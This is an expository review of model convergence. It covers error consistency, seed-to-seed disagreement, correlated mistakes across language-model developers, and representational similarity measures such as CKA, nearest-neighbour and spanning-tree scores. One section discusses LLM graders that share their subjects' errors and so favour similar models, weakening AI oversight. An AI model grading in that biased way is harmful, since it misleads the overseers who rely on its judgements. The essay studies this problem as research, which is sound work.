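Two models have less room to differ on a question with only one right answer than in an essay or a metaphor. As they become more accurate, they agree more often even if they are not becoming more alike in other ways, so the evidence for or against convergence has to come from the mistakes they still make.

### How much agreement accuracy forces

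Two models can't disagree on a larger share of items than the sum of their error rates. If each is right 90 per cent of the time, they can disagree on at most 20 per cent of items, and at 99 per cent accuracy the limit is 2 per cent.

How close they come to this limit depends on how many errors they share. Suppose two models each get 100 items wrong on a yes-or-no test of 1,000 items, and 50 of these errors are on the same items. The models agree on those 50 items, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. They disagree on the other 50 errors of each model, for a total of 100 items, or 10 per cent. If both improve to 99 per cent accuracy and still share half of their errors, they disagree on only 10 items, or 1 per cent.

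Error consistency corrects for the effect of accuracy. Geirhos and colleagues proposed it in 2020 to compare image classifiers with people, and Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, give the formula as

k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of items that both models get right or both get wrong. c_exp is the share expected if their errors were unrelated, which is the product of the two accuracies plus the product of the two error rates. A k of 0 means that the models' errors overlap as much as expected by chance, and a k of 1 means that the models err on exactly the same items.

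| Accuracy of each model (per cent) | Disagreement (per cent) | c_obs | c_exp | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| 99 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.9802 | 0.49 |

Disagreement fell tenfold, but the pattern of errors barely changed. If both models have error rate e and share a fraction s of their errors, the formula for k simplifies to (s − e)/(1 − e). If s stays fixed as e shrinks, k rises slightly towards s because fewer errors coincide by chance.

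Error consistency is hard to measure for very accurate models. At 99 per cent accuracy, each model makes only ten errors on a test of 1,000 items, and one more shared error raises k by 0.1. Mistakes in the answer key also matter more. If the key is wrong on ten items, two models that answer every item correctly will both be marked wrong on those ten, so each scores 99 per cent and k is 1.

### Runs that disagree as often as they err

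Some networks that differ only in their random seed can realistically share half of their errors. *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) found that two runs of an image classifier disagree on about as many test images as each gets wrong. On a yes-or-no test, two equally accurate runs disagree this often exactly when they share half of their errors. Nakkiran and Bansal had observed the same equality in 2020 for networks trained on separate sets of examples. It is more surprising for runs trained on the same examples, which one might expect to agree nearly all the time.

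The explanation is calibration. A set of runs is calibrated if the share of runs that choose an answer matches how often that answer is right. Suppose the tomato grower trains many sorters and picks out the photographs that 70 per cent of them label "ripe". If the sorters are calibrated as a set, 70 per cent of these tomatoes really are ripe. Two sorters chosen at random disagree when one answers "ripe" and the other "unripe", which has a probability of

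0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42

A single sorter's error rate is the same sum. Of the tomatoes, 70 per cent are ripe, and 30 per cent of the sorters mislabel them. The other 30 per cent are unripe, and 70 per cent of the sorters mislabel those. For photographs that a share q of the sorters label "ripe", the disagreement rate and the error rate are both 2q(1 − q), so the two are equal when averaged over all photographs. Jiang and colleagues prove the same result for any number of classes.

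They tested the equality with sets of 100 networks trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. The table gives percentages.

| What differed between the runs | Average error | Average disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 33.7 | 30.7 |
| Order of the training photographs | 33.5 | 30.2 |
| The training photographs themselves | 34.1 | 35.4 |

Runs trained on entirely separate photographs disagreed only about five points more than runs trained on the same ones. Sharing training examples therefore explains little of the agreement between runs, although both sets of photographs came from the same source.

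Not every set of runs is calibrated. The hundred BERT runs each got about 16 per cent of the familiar MNLI pairs wrong, but two runs disagreed on only 6.9 per cent, so they must have shared more than three-quarters of their errors, probably in part because they started from the same pretrained copy. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, point out that calibration can worsen as disagreement increases, and that checking it on new data requires the right answers. Disagreement is therefore least reliable as an estimate of error in the cases where an estimate would be most useful.

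Where calibration holds, it determines how error consistency changes with accuracy. On a yes-or-no test, calibrated runs share half of their errors at any level of accuracy, but k rises from about 0.29 at 70 per cent accuracy to 0.44 at 90 per cent, and nears 0.5 as accuracy approaches 100 per cent. k can therefore rise somewhat with capability even if the runs share the same fraction of their errors.

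### Does agreement carry over to unfamiliar data?

How often two networks agree on familiar images predicts how often they will agree on many kinds of unfamiliar ones. Miller and colleagues had shown that if one plots each network's accuracy on familiar images against its accuracy on a particular unfamiliar set, the points often fall close to a straight line. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found in *Agreement-on-the-Line* that agreement between pairs of networks follows nearly the same line, even when the networks have different architectures.

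The line is straight only after a rescaling, the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ, which stretches the differences near 100 per cent. For CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of photographs that imitates CIFAR-10, the rule for agreement is

Φ⁻¹(agreement on CIFAR-10.1) = 0.857 Φ⁻¹(agreement on CIFAR-10) − 0.205

Two networks that agree on 95 per cent of the familiar photographs should agree on about 89 per cent of the new ones. If they agree on 99 per cent of the familiar ones, they should agree on about 96 per cent of the new ones. More accurate networks therefore tend to agree more outside their training data too, but disagreement falls by a smaller proportion there. In this example, it falls from 5 to 1 per cent on familiar photographs and from about 11 to 4 per cent on new ones.

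Baek and colleagues tested hundreds of networks on more than 20 unfamiliar data sets. Agreement on the line worked well for new photographs of familiar classes, images with artificial fog or snow, and satellite images. It failed on Camelyon17, a set of cancer tissue images, and on iWildCam, a set of wildlife camera photographs. On Camelyon17, networks that did equally well on familiar images varied widely on unfamiliar ones, much as the BERT runs did on HANS. The rule's failures therefore include the cases where equally capable networks differ most.

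When the rule fails for accuracy, it also fails for agreement. A researcher can therefore check whether it holds for a new collection of images by plotting only how often networks agree, without knowing the right answers. The two lines appear to match only for neural networks. When Baek and colleagues tried other kinds of classifier, such as random forests and nearest-neighbour methods, accuracy still followed a line but agreement followed a different one.

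### Mistakes shared across developers

Language models from different developers differ in much more than their random seeds, so comparing them is a broader test of convergence. Goel and colleagues found that these models' mistakes overlap more as their accuracy rises.

They modified error consistency in two ways. The original measure counts two wrong answers as agreement even if they are different, which matters on multiple-choice tests. It also ignores how confident the models are. Their measure, CAPA, asks how often the models would agree if each picked its answers at random according to its own probabilities. For a question with several options o, that chance is

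Σ p₁(o) p₂(o)

CAPA averages this over all questions, then subtracts chance agreement the same way error consistency does. Chance agreement now includes the possibility that two unrelated models pick the same wrong option.

Suppose two models answer 100 questions with four options each and are always certain of their answers. Both are right on 60 questions, each is right alone on 10, and both are wrong on 20. Their error consistency is 0.52 regardless of which wrong answers they give. Their CAPA is 0.58 if they give the same wrong answer on all 20 of those questions and 0.17 if they never do.

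Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models on two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard. They sorted the models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same band. Average similarity rose clearly from the weakest band to the strongest. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Harder questions increased similarity only slightly.

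CAPA also depends on how confident the models are, which makes this trend harder to interpret. Two exact copies of a model that gives the right answer a probability of 80 per cent on every yes-or-no question have a CAPA of 0, because answers picked at random from those probabilities would agree no more often than expected by chance. If the copies are certain of every answer and right on 80 per cent of the questions, their CAPA is 1. Some of the rise could therefore come from better models being more confident. However, Goel and colleagues report consistent trends with other measures of similarity, so confidence probably isn't the whole explanation.

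Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used a simpler test without probabilities. They counted how often two models gave the same wrong answer to questions they both got wrong. On questions from the Helm leaderboard, which ranks models by their test scores, pairs of models chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33 per cent. On a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the models' wrong answers matched 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random choice.

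Comparing models' shared errors with random choice overstates how closely the models resemble one another, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If 60 per cent of mistakes go to one option and 20 per cent to each of the other two, unrelated models will agree on 44 per cent of the questions they both get wrong, compared with 33 per cent if they chose among the wrong options at random.

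More accurate models agree more often on their errors, which is better evidence for convergence. Kim and colleagues estimated that when two models on Helm are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 74 per cent of the time if both are one standard deviation above the average accuracy, compared with 60 per cent for an average pair. Belonging to the same company adds only 2 points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the same difference in accuracy adds 5 points, while a shared company adds 7 and a shared base architecture 8. Errors in the answer key may contribute to the trend, since two accurate models would both give the true answer and be marked as making the same mistake.

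Shared mistakes cause practical problems. Developers often use one language model to grade another, and a grader that makes the same mistakes will accept wrong answers. Goel and colleagues accounted for accuracy and found that nine such graders still gave higher scores to models similar to themselves. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each rank applicants for the same job and interview the top quarter. If each firm ranked the applicants at random, 0.3 per cent would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. Good human recruiters would also reject some of the same applicants, so only part of this figure comes from shared mistakes.

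### Shared reality or shared ancestry?

Huh and colleagues would expect capable models to share mistakes if they approach the same picture of the world. But if the developers of the strongest models draw more on common sources, this trend could also come from shared data, similar post-training and copying, which may explain similar metaphors too.

Goel and colleagues left out pairs from the same developer to reduce this problem, but a developer can also build on another company's published model or train on its answers. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions both got wrong. The researchers know of no publicly stated link between the two models. Unrelated training could hardly produce such a match, so some models probably have a common origin that their developers haven't disclosed.

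Undisclosed relationships between models could inflate the trend if they are more common among accurate models. Kim and colleagues found that accuracy still predicted shared errors after they controlled for company on both leaderboards and for base architecture on the Hugging Face leaderboard. They could not control for training data in the same way because many developers don't publish it.

Models also tend to make similar errors when forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and it was 0.78 after removing questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

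The high correlation is weaker evidence than it appears, because both models' errors are measured against the same outcome. If two forecasters tossed separate coins to choose between 20 and 80 per cent on every question, and half the outcomes were yes, their forecasts would be unrelated but their errors would have a correlation of 0.74. The real models forecast much better than coin tossers, so the shared outcome should raise their correlation less, but one still can't tell from the 0.77 alone how much their judgement has in common. With only three models, the experiment also can't show whether agreement grows with capability.

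Spiro suggests shared web data, similar training on human feedback and similar architecture as explanations, but did not test them separately. On questions that closed before ChatGPT appeared, human forecasters overestimated and underestimated the same topics as the models, with a correlation of 0.87. This supports the shared data explanation, since the models may have picked up human biases from their training text. But the correlation was calculated across only five topics, and it was −0.28 for later questions.

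Agreement on preferences would need a different explanation, because preferences have no right answer for better models to agree on. *Utility Engineering* (2025) argues that language models have coherent values that aren't just echoes of biases in their training, and treats convergence between different models' values as a separate topic. Even if more capable models did share more preferences, similar post-training could be the reason. When researchers tested twelve frontier models on conflicts between principles, the models often disagreed.

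### Larger BERT models and luck

Training the same model from several seeds rules out most of these other explanations, because the runs share the same data and design. If capability itself makes models' errors more alike, larger models should share more of their errors across seeds than smaller ones do.

An early experiment found the opposite. In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) pretrained BERT models of five sizes, with ten seeds per size, and fine-tuned each model five times. The table compares the smallest and largest models on familiar MNLI pairs. Its error rates and error consistency are derived from the variances they report.

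| | BERT-mini | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate (per cent) | 25.6 | 16.1 |
| Disagreement, different pretraining seeds (per cent) | 10.7 | 10.1 |
| Disagreement, same pretraining but different fine-tuning seeds (per cent) | 7.2 | 8.6 |
| Error consistency, different pretraining seeds | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Error consistency, same pretraining but different fine-tuning seeds | 0.81 | 0.68 |

Larger models made far fewer mistakes but disagreed with each other about as often as smaller ones, so a larger part of their remaining error depended on the seed. One plausible reason is that small models share many errors on sentences that none of them can understand. If larger models can handle most of these sentences, more of their remaining errors will be on borderline cases.

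The largest BERT was less sensitive to the pretraining seed than the smallest, but more sensitive to the fine-tuning seed. From the smallest to the largest, the variance due to pretraining seeds fell from 0.017 to 0.007, while the variance due to fine-tuning seeds rose from 0.036 to 0.043.

Zhong and colleagues also found that, averaged over seeds, BERT-large was less accurate than BERT-mini on at least 4 per cent of the MNLI pairs. Some had wrong or debatable labels, but about two-thirds of the pairs they examined were labelled correctly. Greater capability therefore made some errors more frequent, even though it reduced errors overall. These models are old and very small by today's standards, so the result shows that errors can become less consistent as models improve, but doesn't show that this still happens.

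### Runs that drift apart and come back together

Error consistency depends only on whether each answer is right. Comparing the probabilities that language models give to every possible next token can show finer differences. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) makes this comparison for Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, using five seeds for each size. It reports the average KL divergence between runs at many points in training.

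The runs went through four phases.

1. For about 16 steps, every model gives all tokens nearly equal probabilities, so the runs are similar.
2. Up to about step 256, the models learn how common each token is, and the runs rapidly become more alike.
3. Up to about step 2,000, the models begin to use the surrounding text, and the runs rapidly move apart.
4. After that, the runs slowly become more alike again, but only in the larger models.

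The third phase is surprising because the models continue to get better at predicting text while their predictions become less alike. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model must learn which of two words follows each of two contexts. At first, two runs give both words a probability of 50 per cent in each context, so the KL divergence between the runs is zero. Then run A learns the first context and run B the second, each giving the right word a probability of 90 per cent. Both now predict better, but their average KL divergence has risen to about 0.44 nats. Once each run has learned the other context equally well, the divergence returns to zero.

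In the smallest models, the runs ended training about as far apart as they had started. The larger models reconverged faster. This reconvergence began at the same time as the formation of induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that these heads may help stabilise training, but the timing alone does not establish that they do.

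Agreement also depended on the type of word. Runs with different seeds came to agree on common words and on function words such as "the" and "of". They remained further apart on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and they disagreed more on rare tokens at the end of training than at the start. Two runs may therefore produce nearly the same function words in a text but still differ on the words that carry most of its content.

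The evidence for convergence with size is clear within this range but covers only small models and 4,662 tokens of English text. Fehlauer and colleagues also warn that the gradual increase in step size at the start of training may affect the early phases. Their five seeds included seed 3, which Kishino and colleagues left out of their analysis of the 410-million-parameter model because its training loss had spiked. Including an unstable run would make the largest models look less alike, so it is unlikely to have created the trend.

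### Abilities that some seeds never gain

Average predictions can converge while a particular ability still depends on the random seed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) studied abilities that appear suddenly as models grow. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds for each model size.

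The smallest models all failed on the longer numbers. Once a model had three layers, or two attention heads per layer, most of its runs could either add the longer numbers or hardly add them at all. Further increases in size gradually raised the share of successful runs. A researcher who trained only one run at each size might see the ability appear suddenly, even though greater size had only changed the odds of learning it.

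For this task, results vary most between seeds near the threshold, because every run fails below it and nearly every run succeeds far above it. Scale therefore produces a limited form of convergence, but a model well past the threshold for one ability may be close to the threshold for another. Larger models could therefore still differ by seed on harder tasks.

Pretraining larger language models repeatedly was too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues randomised only the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5 models. They did this 80 times for each setting and continued training on news text mixed with some multiple-choice questions from MMLU. With 10 per cent MMLU questions, the runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into two groups. One group scored close to zero because it didn't produce answers in the right format, while the other scored at least 25 per cent, the score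 expected from guessing. All runs of the 1.5-billion model scored around or above that level, but when the proportion of MMLU questions was lower, they split in the same way.

Some researchers have argued that abilities only seem to appear suddenly because each answer is scored as right or wrong. Zhao and colleagues therefore also measured the loss, which changes smoothly with the model's probabilities, and the runs still fell into two groups. The runs' overall training loss did not split this way, so runs that appear equally capable by that measure can still differ in a specific ability.

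A grammatical task gives a stronger reason to doubt that increasing model size always makes runs with different seeds behave more alike. Models had to turn statements into questions, such as changing "The dog that has barked will sleep" to "Will the dog that has barked sleep?" A model could use the sentence's structure to identify and move the main auxiliary verb, "will", or it could wrongly move the first auxiliary, "has". The training questions fit both rules. With one mixture of training sentences, three-layer models clustered around 70 per cent accuracy on test sentences that distinguish the rules, and apparently followed neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100 per cent, but some scored 0.

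The larger models were more systematic but could differ more from one another. Two runs with 70 per cent accuracy can disagree on at most 60 per cent of the test sentences, but if one run always follows one rule and another always follows the other, they disagree on every sentence. Accuracy limits disagreement only on tests that every capable run passes. When training doesn't determine which of two rules a model learns, a larger model may be more consistent in applying whichever one it learned.

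It is uncertain how far these results extend to frontier models. Zhao and colleagues describe training many seeds at large scale as prohibitively expensive, though they cite Madaan and colleagues (2024) as evidence that larger models can also vary widely between runs on unfamiliar data. Fehlauer and colleagues compared repeated pretraining runs only up to 410 million parameters. The studies by Goel, Kim and their colleagues include much stronger models, but those models differ in data, design and ancestry as well as seed. Fully training one frontier model several times, changing only the seed, would show whether its remaining errors are shared across runs or vary by chance.

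## Do internal representations become more alike with scale?

Agreement on answers is only indirect evidence for the Platonic hypothesis, which is about representations. Researchers have tested directly whether representations grow more alike as models improve, but the results depend heavily on how they measure similarity.

### Two ways to compare representations

Researchers give both networks the same n inputs and compare how the inputs relate to one another inside each network.

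The mutual nearest-neighbour score looks only at which inputs are close together. For each input i, one lists the k inputs with the most similar activations in network A, does the same for network B, and counts how many inputs appear on both lists. If N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the lists, the score is

m = (1/n) Σ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses every pair of inputs. One subtracts a network's average activation, then fills a table K with the inner product of every two inputs' activations, which is large if they differ from the average in the same direction. The other network gives a table L, and CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables:

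CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

CKA and the neighbour score both equal 1 for a perfect match, but they can disagree widely. Suppose two tomato-sorting networks each have a layer with one unit, and the grower shows both networks the same two green, two half-ripe and two ripe tomatoes. The unit in network A outputs 0 and 1 for the green pair, 10 and 11 for the half-ripe pair, and 20 and 21 for the ripe pair. Network B swaps the green and half-ripe values. In both networks, each tomato's nearest neighbour is the other tomato of the same ripeness, so the neighbour score for k = 1 is 1. CKA is only 0.25, because the pairs lie in a different order.

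### The evidence from 2024

Huh and colleagues used the neighbour score with k = 10 to compare 78 vision models, now out of date, on 1,000 photographs of places. They also counted how many of 19 other image tasks each model could solve. Models that solved more tasks had more similar representations. However, most of the 78 were fairly small networks trained on assorted collections of real and synthetic images, so the weak models may have differed because of their unusual training images rather than because they were weak.

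Their better-known test compared vision models with language models. They gave the vision models pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the captions, then checked whether pictures that were neighbours in a vision model had captions that were neighbours in a language model. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models. More detailed captions also improved the match. Copying is a less likely explanation here than for the shared mistakes of chat models, because most of the vision models had learned from images without captions.

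The highest score was only 0.16, so on average fewer than two of an item's ten neighbours in one model were also its neighbours in the other. This is still far better than chance, since unrelated representations would score about 0.01 on average (10/1,023) for the 1,024 pictures and captions in this test. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or real disagreement.

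They had tried CKA first and found only a very weak trend, even among models of the same kind. They argue that CKA is too strict because it also depends on how a network relates unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates. When they widened the neighbourhoods in a hybrid of the two measures, the trend became less clear.

### Why wider networks look more alike

CKA has a more serious flaw, which is that unrelated representations can get high scores if they are wide enough. Suppose two layers of d units respond to n inputs with independent random numbers of average 0 and variance 1. An input's inner product with itself is about d, while its inner product with any other input is a random number of typical size √d. When one multiplies the two tables entry by entry, the random entries cancel out on average, but the n diagonal entries add up to about nd². The sum of squares in each table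 is about nd² from the diagonal and n²d from everything else. This gives

CKA ≈ nd² / (nd² + n²d) = d/(n + d)

With 1,000 inputs, two layers with nothing in common have an expected similarity score of 0.5 at width 1,000 and 0.8 at width 4,000. In a wide layer, each input resembles itself far more than it resembles any other input, so the tables of similarities between inputs look alike for all wide layers. Using more inputs reduces the problem, and with 100,000 the expected score at width 4,000 would be about 0.04.

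The bias also affects networks that really are similar. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić consider two layers with a shared signal that makes up half of each layer's variance. Their CKA would be 0.25 with unlimited inputs, but with a fixed number of inputs it approaches 1 as the layers get wider. The chance level of the neighbour score, k/(n − 1), does not depend on width.

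Depth also biases both measures. Researchers usually don't know which layers of two models correspond, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers to compare and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so the highest score tends to be larger for the deeper models by chance alone. More capable models are often wider and deeper, so raw scores could rise with capability even if the representations were not converging.

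### Testing against shuffled captions

Gröger and colleagues remove both biases by measuring the chance level for each pair of models. They shuffle the captions at random, so that the pictures no longer match them, then compare every pair of layers again and record the highest score. Shuffling leaves the widths, depths and activations as they were and destroys only the link between each picture and its caption. After many shuffles, they find the score τ that only about 5 per cent of them exceed. A raw score s then becomes

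(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or 0 if s is below τ. For example, a raw score of 0.85 becomes 0.70 if τ is 0.5, but only 0.25 if τ is 0.8.

They applied this calibration to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, following the set-up of Huh and colleagues. It reduced the correlation between CKA and the language models' capability ranking from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for the Procrustes score, which measures how closely one set of activations can be rotated onto another, fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while the correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They found the same difference between the scores when comparing video models with language models, although the neighbour score rose clearly only for the larger video models.

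The correlation of 0.45 is weak evidence for or against a remaining trend, because the 204 pairs involve only twelve language models from three families. The result for neighbours is much clearer. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are converging on which inputs are close to which, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. It is weaker than the Platonic one, since identical distances would guarantee identical neighbours, but many different sets of distances can produce the same neighbours.

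### Neighbours or distances?

You et al. object that the neighbour score and CKA differ in two ways, either of which could explain the contrast between them. The neighbour score is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA covers all pairs of inputs and depends on how similar they are. In September 2026 they introduced a measure that covers the whole set of inputs but ignores exact distances. For each network, they connect all n inputs with n − 1 links so that the total length of the links is as small as possible. The result is called a minimum spanning tree, and the score is the share of links that the two networks' trees have in common.

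In the tomato example, each tree has five links. Three of them, one per pair, join the two tomatoes in a pair, and both networks have these. The other two join one pair to the next, and they differ because the pairs lie in a different order in each network. The trees share three of five links, so the score is 0.6.

In the same kind of test on 204 pairs of models, the calibrated tree score generally rose with capability, as the neighbour score did. The two had a rank correlation of 0.968. You and colleagues conclude that networks also converge on global structure, provided that structure is defined only by which inputs are connected.

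The tree score is less global than this suggests. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and a single link can connect at most two inputs to their nearest neighbours. At least 512 of the 1,023 links in this test must therefore join nearest neighbours, so some of the correlation is built into the measure. The scores could rise together even if the longer links between distant groups did not become more alike. You et al. acknowledge that the tree captures only one form of global structure.

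Their test of distances is more informative. They kept the shared neighbours and shared links but gave each a weight that depends on how well the two networks agree on its length. If D_A and D_B are the two lengths, after rescaling each network's distances to a common size, the weight is

w = exp(−|ln D_A − ln D_B| / t)

A smaller t makes the test stricter. A link that is 10 per cent longer in one network has a weight of 0.91 at t = 1, 0.39 at t = 0.1, and less than 0.0001 at t = 0.01. The table gives the calibrated scores as a percentage of the unweighted scores.

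| t | Neighbours | Tree links |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6 | 83.0 |
| 0.1 | 39.2 | 34.9 |
| 0.01 | 5.8 | 5.5 |

Stricter tests necessarily lower scores, so You and colleagues also checked whether scores still rose with capability. The upward trend weakened under stricter tests for both neighbours and tree links, even when they used only the rank order of models within each family. It therefore seems to matter more whether the test compares identities or exact distances than whether it is local or global.

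The table also suggests that the distances are not wildly different. The percentages at t = 1 and t = 0.1 are about what we would expect if the length of a shared link typically differed by 10 or 15 per cent between the two networks. This match may not be impressive, because distances in wide layers often fall within a narrow range anyway. But it means that the claim that distances converge weakly is mainly about fine-grained agreement.

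### Do similar representations mean similar behaviour?

A similarity score is more useful if it predicts how networks behave. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested this on the hundred BERT runs that generalised differently on HANS. They chose the run with the highest accuracy on HANS pairs whose words overlap but whose hypothesis does not follow from the premise. They measured how far every other run's representations were from that run's, using only ordinary MNLI sentences. If the similarity measure is useful, runs that are further away should differ more in HANS accuracy.

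They repeated the comparison for each of BERT's 12 layers and averaged the rank correlations. Besides CKA and Procrustes distance, they tested projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis (PWCCA), which identifies directions in the two networks that vary together. They also tried harder cases, in which the runs did not share a pretrained copy.

| Networks | Out-of-distribution test | CKA | Procrustes | PWCCA |
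|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 BERT runs with different fine-tuning seeds | Word overlap (HANS) | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| 100 smaller BERT runs with 10 pretraining and 10 fine-tuning seeds | Antonyms | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| The same 100 runs | Numbers | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| 100 image classifiers trained from different seeds | Distorted photographs | 0.04 | 0.06 | – |

The HANS result is encouraging because differences on familiar sentences give some indication of how runs will treat unfamiliar ones. But even a correlation of 0.57 accounts for only about a third of the variation in rank, and the measures were of little use in the other tests. One reason may be that accuracy varied less between runs in those tests than on HANS. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt also suggest that accounting for pretraining and fine-tuning seeds together may be harder.

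CKA did worst on HANS, probably because it depends mostly on the directions in which activations vary most. A direction with ten times the variance of another counts a hundred times as much. The researchers had to delete 97 per cent of the directions in BERT's last layer, starting with those of least variance, before its CKA with the original layer fell as low as that of a last layer trained from another seed. By then, the accuracy of a simple classifier that used the layer to judge whether film reviews were positive had fallen from 80 to 63 per cent, where guessing gives 50. Two layers can therefore have a high CKA even if one lacks information that the other has.

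PWCCA has the opposite weakness. By this measure, the seventh layer of one BERT run differed more from the seventh layer of another run than from any other layer in its own network. By CKA, the two seventh layers were closer to each other than to layers a few steps away. The choice of measure can therefore affect whether two runs with different seeds seem to have learned the same representation.

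### Similar probabilities, different representations

One might still expect networks to have similar representations if they agree on the probability of every answer and not only on the most likely one. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, studied this for a broad class of networks that includes language models and ordinary image classifiers. These networks turn an input x into a list of numbers f(x), the final representation, and have another list g(y) for each possible answer y. The probability of an answer is

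p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

where the dot stands for the inner product and the sum runs over all possible answers y′.

Earlier researchers had proved that if two such networks give exactly the same probabilities for every input, a linear map turns one network's final representations into the other's. The proof requires that the representations and the answers' lists use all the available dimensions. This is called an identifiability result, because the outputs determine the representation except for a known kind of transformation, in this case a linear one.

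Nearly equal probabilities give no such guarantee. Suppose two networks see a photograph of a cat and give these probabilities:

| Network | Cat | Dog | Lorry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9990 | 0.0009 | 0.0001 |
| B | 0.9990 | 0.0001 | 0.0009 |

The KL divergence between the two networks' output distributions is less than 0.002 nats, and an accuracy test would show no difference. But network A represents the cat as nine times more like a dog than like a lorry, and network B does the reverse.

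Nielsen and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between two networks' outputs can be arbitrarily small while no linear map comes close to matching their representations. In their construction, the vectors for the possible answers are arranges like the spokes of a wheel, and each input's vector points closest to the spoke for its right answer. A second network has the same wheel with the labels in a different order. Lengthening the spokes makes both networks more certain of the right answer, so their probabilities become nearly the same, but the labels stay in different places. In a numerical example, lengthening the spokes from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.887 to 0.0001 nats, while the average correlation between the best-matched directions never rose above 0.001.

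A similar rearrangement appeared in two networks trained on CIFAR-10. One placed lorries between cars and ships, while the other placed them between cars and horses. Their test losses were almost the same, at 1.19 and 1.18. However, each network had only two dimensions for representing ten classes, which limits how many classes can be neighbours, and their output probabilities differed widely, with a KL divergence of about 1.1 nats. The example shows that networks with almost the same loss can have different representations, but it doesn't show this for networks with nearly identical outputs.

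Closeness does carry over if one measures it by the logarithms of the probabilities, so that unlikely answers count as much as likely ones. In the cat example, the two networks differ by ln 9, or 2.2, on the log-probability of a dog. The distance that Nielsen and colleagues propose rescales the log-probabilities and measures how much the gap between the two networks varies across inputs and across answers. If this distance is at most ε and the representations have M dimensions, their dissimilarity is at most

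2Mε

on a scale where 0 is a perfect match. This is the first bound of its kind, but it is loose. It says nothing unless ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.25 for two dimensions but about 0.0007 for the 768 dimensions of BERT's base version. Even the two-dimensional CIFAR-10 networks were too far apart for it to apply.

Nielsen and colleagues also provide some direct evidence that larger networks differ less between seeds. They trained small classifiers to label points on a plane, with 20 seeds for each of five widths from 16 to 256 units, and kept only the classifiers with more than 90 per cent accuracy. The wider networks had more similar log-probabilities and final representations, which supports the argument that larger networks are more likely to find the same solution. But the final representation had two dimensions at every width, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of the extra freedom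 that Theiss and colleagues describe in wider layers.

### Differences that a similarity score can miss

Even if representations really do become more alike, networks can continue to handle unusual inputs differently. Only about one in 3,000 MNLI training pairs distinguished the grammatical rule from the shortcuts, so a random sample of 1,024 training pairs would usually contain none. Two networks could therefore follow different rules and still arrange all 1,024 pairs in nearly the same way.

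Similar representations can also hide different circuits, as when runs with similar residual streams have attention heads that don't match.

Some differences in style change neither the neighbour score nor CKA. Adding the same vector c to a language model's final representation of every input leaves the distances between inputs unchanged, and CKA subtracts the average anyway. But it multiplies the odds of each word y, relative to a word whose output vector has an inner product of zero with c, by exp(c·g(y)), where g(y) is the output vector of y. The changed model can therefore give a word such as "certainly" higher odds in every context, and a classifier could recognise the model by how often it uses that word, even though its neighbour score and CKA with the original model are both 1.
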